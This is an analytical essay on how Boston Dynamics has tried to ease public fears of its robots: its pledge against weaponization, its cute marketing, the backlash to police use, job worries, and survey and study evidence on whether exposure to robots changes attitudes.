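In February 2021 the Brooklyn art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot for a project called "Spot's Rampage", and let people on the internet take turns driving it around a mock gallery and firing. MSCHF argued that cheerful dance videos distracted people from the police and military work such robots would do. Boston Dynamics condemned the project before it began, objecting to any portrayal of its technology that promoted violence, harm or intimidation. MSCHF claimed that the company had offered it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun, and that the offer made the group more eager to go ahead.

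Later videos showed robots with real guns. Playter told senators that people often made these videos to go viral, using robots "reminiscent of fictionalized movie characters", and that the videos had spread fear and condemnation well beyond social media. He worried about the public image of armed robots as well as the danger they posed. An armed robot from any manufacturer could hurt Boston Dynamics, much as the "Bosstown Dynamics" parodies had, because few viewers check who built it.

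In October 2022 Boston Dynamics published an open letter with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree. The six promised not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter set no penalty for a company that broke the promise, and it could not bind other manufacturers or stop a buyer from adding a weapon later. Boston Dynamics had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that someone has armed it, but Playter told the senators that this was "a complex, substantial undertaking" and asked the government to fund research.

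Playter made the pledge partly for commercial reasons. He told PwC that the industry he hoped to build "only exists if people trust robots". The company had a strong motive to keep its pledge, because an armed Spot would badly hurt sales to factories. This commercial motive also explains why the pledge was so narrow, since exempting the military does little harm to those sales.

### Cute robots and police robots

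*Stop making robots cute!* (Waite, 2024) developed MSCHF's complaint into a general argument. Spot has appeared on a fashion catwalk, in a video with the K-pop group BTS and in popular TikTok clips where it line dances or performs ballet. One viewer commented on a clip, "The least scared I've ever been of a Boston Dynamics robot", and added that the company should hire whoever made it to do its marketing. The playful approach worked for at least that viewer, and its success worried Waite. The same model had patrolled with New York police in 2021 until a public backlash ended the trial, and the American military had paid for its predecessors. Waite also noted that Hyundai's group produces tanks, and thought that people who warm to a robot should be suspicious of what its maker is doing out of sight.

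In 2021 Michael Perry, then the company's vice-president of business development, told the magazine Dazed that much of the reaction to the New York robot came from people "assuming a use that the robot was not being used for" and abilities it didn't have. "The robot is not designed to harm people, right?" he said. Perry was probably right that many people overestimated Spot, but his company had spent years releasing videos that encouraged them to. A robot's design also doesn't determine how a police force will use it. Playter was more concrete when he told the Senate that Boston Dynamics now required American police customers to write a policy on how they use Spot and share it with their communities.

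Waite also quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 2017 urged designers to "banish cutesy 'human' touches", which he called "false advertising". Dennett was mainly worried about machines with some intelligence, because people charmed by them might rely on them too much and let them make moral decisions. The objection hardly applied to Spot at the time, since it made no such decisions. It applies better to an Atlas that talks, looks people in the eye and runs a large language model, features that Bollini and Hepler were discussing in 2026.

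Live Science described the electric Atlas as creepy. Writing about the same launch a week later, Waite thought the robot's rounded limbs and lamp-like head made it cuter than the old Atlas.

### Factory work and cartwheels

The company's publicity in 2026 still mixed work with spectacle. At CES, the Las Vegas technology show, a troupe of Spots opened Hyundai's presentation on 5 January by dancing to a K-pop song. Atlas then got up off the floor, walked around for several minutes, waved to the crowd and swivelled its head. WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) noted that robot makers rarely risk live demonstrations, because they can cut failures from a video, and that a Russian humanoid had fallen on its face in public two months earlier. An engineer was piloting Atlas, however, so the demonstration showed little of what the robot could do by itself.

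In Boston Dynamics (2026), the press release for the show, Playter called the new Atlas a first step towards "useful robots that can walk into our homes". Ten weeks later, the company's announcement for the March webinar said the robot's form signalled "a machine rather than a companion or friendly assistant". Factory work may well lead to household robots, as Playter had long argued, but the company was promoting the idea of a household robot while giving Atlas the look of a factory machine.

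*60 Minutes* showed Atlas learning to work in Hyundai's Georgia plant, while other footage showed it running, dancing and turning cartwheels. Playter had told IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that the company was "not anxious to just show some whiz-bang tech", but it still had far more stunts to film than finished factory work. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) cites a May report that the company was making only four Atlases a month. The company planned to make 30,000 humanoids by 2028.

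Rohit Prasad became chief executive in October. Pearl described his job as turning a company known for "unsettling robot videos that go viral" into a normal manufacturer. Prasad's background is in AI. He made his name with the voice assistant Alexa, and in his first statement he promised to advance "Physical AI". Playter, his predecessor, had spent years asking people not to confuse robots with chatbots.

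## Does seeing robots at work reduce fear?

Jokes and a friendlier head were one way to calm people, but Playter also pointed to the jobs the robots do. He told senators in 2023 that robots in the real world are "overwhelmingly positive", and asked them not to let "fearful narratives" overshadow the dull, dirty and dangerous work robots do. According to a short summary from Boston Dynamics, he told the podcast POLITICO Tech that ideas of a robot takeover were fantasies sustained by fear.

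Playter doesn't seem to have said outright that fear fades as people get used to robots, but his Senate statement implies that people who knew about the robots' useful work would think of that before *Terminator*. In January 2026 he said that anyone who saw how hard it is to get a robot through a simple task would stop worrying about sentience. He also said that workers like the robots once they get to run them. He told PwC that warehouse employees were excited by the chance and saw it as a way to advance their skills.

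Each of these claims could be true without the others. A warehouse worker may enjoy operating a robot and still expect it to replace a colleague. Someone who watches Atlas fall over learns about that robot, but not about how the police will use Spot.

### A switch, a truck and a hostage

Playter told both PwC and the Lex Fridman Podcast about Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility. To disconnect a power plant from the grid, somebody has to open a large breaker switch, and occasionally the current jumps across the gap, which is called an arc flash. "People die doing this," Playter said. The utility's staff remotely controlled a Spot with an arm to flip up a cover, press a button and unscrew the switch with a ratchet. He guessed the first attempt took about an hour.

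They had done it without help from Boston Dynamics, which then bought the same equipment for its own lab. The company's engineers worked on software that would let an operator point out the switch and the socket on a tablet and leave the movements in between to the robot.

This is probably his best example, because the benefit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of robots. If the switch flashes, nobody is standing next to it. But the robot makes the job safer because its operator is somewhere else, and Playter himself called a mobile robot with a distant operator frightening once somebody straps a gun to it. The Ontario job shows that one owner used the robot well, but it can't reassure people about what other owners will do.

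For Stretch, he gave the example of unloading trailers, which can reach 120 degrees Fahrenheit inside in summer and hold boxes of up to 50 pounds. He said that at DHL, Maersk and Gap the people who used to unload the trailers by hand were now operating the robot. But he was speaking in late April 2023, and Boston Dynamics had delivered its first Stretch robots only that January. It was too early to know how many of those people would still have the work once a warehouse had twenty robots. Stretch had also never frightened the public much, so a warm welcome for it is weak evidence of how people would react to Atlas.

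The Florida case comes from Playter's Senate statement. Police there used a Spot to see into a car where a hostage-taker was holding a three-year-old, and then rescued the child unharmed. The statement links to a case study on the website of a company called Flymotion, not to a police report, and doesn't cover what officers would have done without the robot. Spot's ability to look inside places that officers can't safely approach is valuable in a hostage rescue, but it also worries people who don't want the police looking into their homes.

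All of these results come from Boston Dynamics or its customers. Playter did not say how many injuries had been avoided or how many unloaders had become operators.

The number of robots at work has grown. Playter said in April 2023 that about 1,100 Spots were in use, nearly three times as many as two years earlier. By 2026 Spot was working in hundreds of factories, foundries and other industrial sites, according to Boston Dynamics, and DHL had signed up for more than 1,000 additional Stretch robots. Estrada (2026), in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*, reported that Hyundai had committed to deploying about 50,000 robots at Hyundai and Kia sites, a figure that may include machines other than Atlas.

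Nearly all of this work happens where the public can't see it. Employees at a chip plant may pass Spot every day, but most other people will know it from videos. This seriously limits Playter's argument, which relies on an experience that few people have. Spot will soon become more visible in the United Arab Emirates. Boston Dynamics says it will inspect parks there and do "other monitoring tasks", so people who meet it may reasonably wonder what it is monitoring.

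Amanda McMaster, the company's finance chief, told Fortune that workers give the robots names. This is one sign that familiarity helps, since people who name a robot have probably stopped being afraid of it. But they may not see it as a tool, and Playter had warned that people who identify with a robot tend to overrate its intelligence.

### Robots in police hands

New Yorkers saw a Spot at work, and many disliked it. The city's police began leasing one in 2020 and nicknamed it Digidog. Officers used it only a few times, including at a hostage situation in the Bronx and an incident in a public housing building in Manhattan. Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021) describes how photographs and videos spread and a public backlash drew in elected officials. Some people objected to the cost, others to the threat to civil liberties, and many found the robot creepy.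 The police ended the lease early, in 2021.

David Gunkel, a professor of communication at Northern Illinois University, told the magazine that a public housing project was a poor choice of location because the robot added to a large imbalance of power between the police and the residents. The deployment also came when people were questioning police behavior and spending. He thought the public would have responded very differently if the robot had rescued someone from a fire.

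Gunkel's view partly supports Playter's, since it implies that people can come to accept a robot that does the right kind of job. But Digidog had already been sent to a hostage situation, a job much like the one for which Playter praised the Florida robot, and that didn't prevent its withdrawal. Photographs of the police robot at a housing project evidently had more influence on public opinion.

In April 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced that Digidog would return as part of a new set of police robots and devices. A mayor can bring back a machine that residents still dislike, so his announcement doesn't show that the public had got used to the robot.

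The narrow vote in Los Angeles that year shows the same division. Playter had treated the robot there as a distraction from the real issue of how the police and their communities get along. Gunkel, speaking about New York, saw that relationship as a main cause of the hostility to the robot. Gunkel's explanation fits the objections better, because if people mainly feared a robot uprising, it should have mattered less whether the robot belonged to the police or to a brewery.

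Police forces were only a small part of Boston Dynamics' customer base, but Playter required American police forces to write and share a policy on their use of Spot. He also urged the Justice Department and the FBI to publish guidance.

A written policy is useful because residents can hold the police to it. But Playter described it as "a way of educating" the public and making clear that the robot benefits everyone. He did not mention any requirement that a community agree to the policy or any penalty for a department that ignores it. A resident worried about surveillance would learn what the police intend to do but have no say in it.

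People's reactions to a robot may depend on who is with it. In *What's That Robot Doing Here?*, researchers arranged chance encounters with robot dogs, sometimes with a visible sign of human control such as a leash. In interviews, participants reacted well to the presence of another person. This is weak evidence at best, because the two rounds of the study had only 26 and 22 participants and their questionnaire scores mostly showed no significant difference. The finding may also not apply to police robots, because people may fear the officer holding the leash.

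### Jobs

Playter told Fridman that every big technological change brings "automation anxiety". He expected the people who now unload trucks to operate the robots instead, and said that employers in ageing countries were finding such jobs harder to fill. He conceded to PwC that there might be "some displacement". He went further with the senators, telling them he was concerned that robots would at first disrupt existing jobs, especially in warehouses. He also expected people to see a robot with legs as a more direct replacement for a worker than a conveyor belt. He proposed government support for training so that someone who lifts boxes could become a "robot wrangler".

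By January 2026, Playter was stressing how much help the robots need. He told CBS that people have to build, train and service them, according to eWeek.

That is true, but it doesn't settle how many people will have work. Playter told Fridman that a Stretch typically pays for itself in two years. Some of that return could come from faster unloading, or from shifts that nobody wanted to work. If it comes from lower wage bills, one operator must be replacing several unloaders, and Playter didn't say how many robots one person runs. Training robots is an even weaker source of jobs, because eWeek reports that Boston Dynamics copies each new skill to every Atlas, so a small team could teach thousands of them. Building and servicing the robots would take more people as the fleet grows, though not necessarily the former unloaders.

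Hyundai's union in South Korea reportedly objected to Atlas in the same month. Seeing Atlas struggle with a simple task comforts workers who fear for their jobs only briefly, if at all, because people who see the robot every day will be among the first to notice when it improves.

European surveys suggest that this kind of worry grew as robots came closer to ordinary life. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared face-to-face interviews with 80,396 people in 27 countries from 2012, 2014 and 2017. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average general opinion of robots fell from 6.2 to 5.8, or about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Comfort with the idea of a robot assistant at work fell further, from 5.1 to 4.2, or 0.3 standard deviations, and almost all of this drop came after 2014. Both shifts are modest, but they are about as large as those researchers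 usually get when they try to change people's attitudes.

People became slightly more comfortable with robot surgery over the same years, so they did not turn against every use of robots, although they still liked robot surgery less than a robot at work. Blue-collar workers were a little more negative than white-collar workers. These findings look more like concern about jobs than dread of machines in general, though no question covered people's reasons or a robot revolt.

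Gnambs and Appel suggest that people focus on a new technology's benefits while it is still far off, and more on its drawbacks as it gets closer. If so, Playter's industry could expect more resistance as it grew. Gnambs and Appel also think alarming news reports may have played a part, and they expect opinions to improve once people have used robots themselves. They can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right, because each survey sampled different people.

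The decline may have stopped since then. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), based on interviews with 26,415 people in spring 2024, found that 62 percent had a positive view of robots and AI at work, one percentage point more than in 2017. The share who expected these technologies to destroy more jobs than they create had fallen by eight points but was still 66 percent.

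Opinions also depended heavily on how the technology would be used. Two-thirds welcomed digital technologies that improve workers' safety, which supports Playter's case for robots in dangerous jobs. But 63 percent objected to using them to monitor workers, and 78 percent to using them to fire people automatically. About three-quarters wanted workers involved when employers design and adopt new technology. Learning more about what a robot can do would not remove these objections, because they concern how employers might use it.

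### Watching a robot and driving one

People who have used robots like them more. According to Robohub, 82 percent of Europeans with experience of robots viewed them positively in a 2014 Eurobarometer survey, compared with 60 percent of those without. Some of the gap probably exists because people who already like robots are more likely to buy or work with one. The same survey, which is also part of Gnambs and Appel's data, recorded a fall in robot use only in Germany, yet Europeans as a whole viewed robots slightly less favorably than they had two years before.

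*Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) had about 18 people work with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Those who had never dealt with a robot before rated Baxter as more intelligent than the others did, which is consistent with Playter's claim about sentience. But the two groups showed no significant difference in their negative attitudes towards robots. This suggests that people can come to see a robot as less intelligent without liking it more, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real difference in attitudes.

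The largest test with a Boston Dynamics robot took place in a shopping mall in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (2026), Park, Van de Zande and colleagues let visitors drive a Spot around a small obstacle course designed to look like a factory, a home, a hospital or a disaster site. They analysed short questionnaires that 753 people filled in before and after. Half of the drivers used the controls for three and a half minutes or less.

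Afterwards, people said they would feel more comfortable encountering a robot in every setting the questionnaire listed. On a five-point scale, the average comfort rating rose by about 0.2 points for factories, homes, hospitals and offices, and by 0.46 for disaster sites. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers said they felt excited, and 5 percent said they felt scared.

This is decent evidence that people warm to a robot when they get to operate it, as Playter claimed of warehouse workers, but it is weaker than one might expect from the sample size. The participants had chosen to drive a robot, friendly staff stood by to help, and they answered the second questionnaire straight afterwards. The study had no comparison group that spent those minutes doing something else. Several of the researchers work at the RAI Institute, which Marc Raibert runs and Hyundai funds. The institute calls it "an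 open question" whether such an experience can change attitudes for long. Park and colleagues also note that earlier studies of exposure to robots had conflicting results.

The study gives less support to the idea that seeing robots at work is enough to make people comfortable with them. Some visitors watched others drive while they queued, but this made no detectable difference to their comfort before their own turn. People who had already seen a Spot in person were no more comfortable with the idea of a robot in a factory than people who had seen only pictures or videos (4.03 against 4.08). Both groups were more comfortable than the few who had never come across Spot, who averaged 3.52. The company's videos may therefore do less harm than the comments beneath them suggest, though people who avoid such videos may differ in other ways too.

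People also already believed that robots are useful. Before they touched the controls, they rated Spot's suitability for disaster work at 4.2 out of 5, higher than for any other setting, but they rated their comfort at meeting a robot in a disaster at only 3.4. Believing that robots suit the dangerous jobs Playter kept telling people about had not put them at ease. After the drive, they were less likely to suggest heavy labour as a task for a robot and more likely to suggest entertainment or play.

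The drivers also controlled the robot and could press a button to make it sit. A housing project resident who meets a police Spot has no such control, and a warehouse worker has it only as long as the employer still needs an operator.
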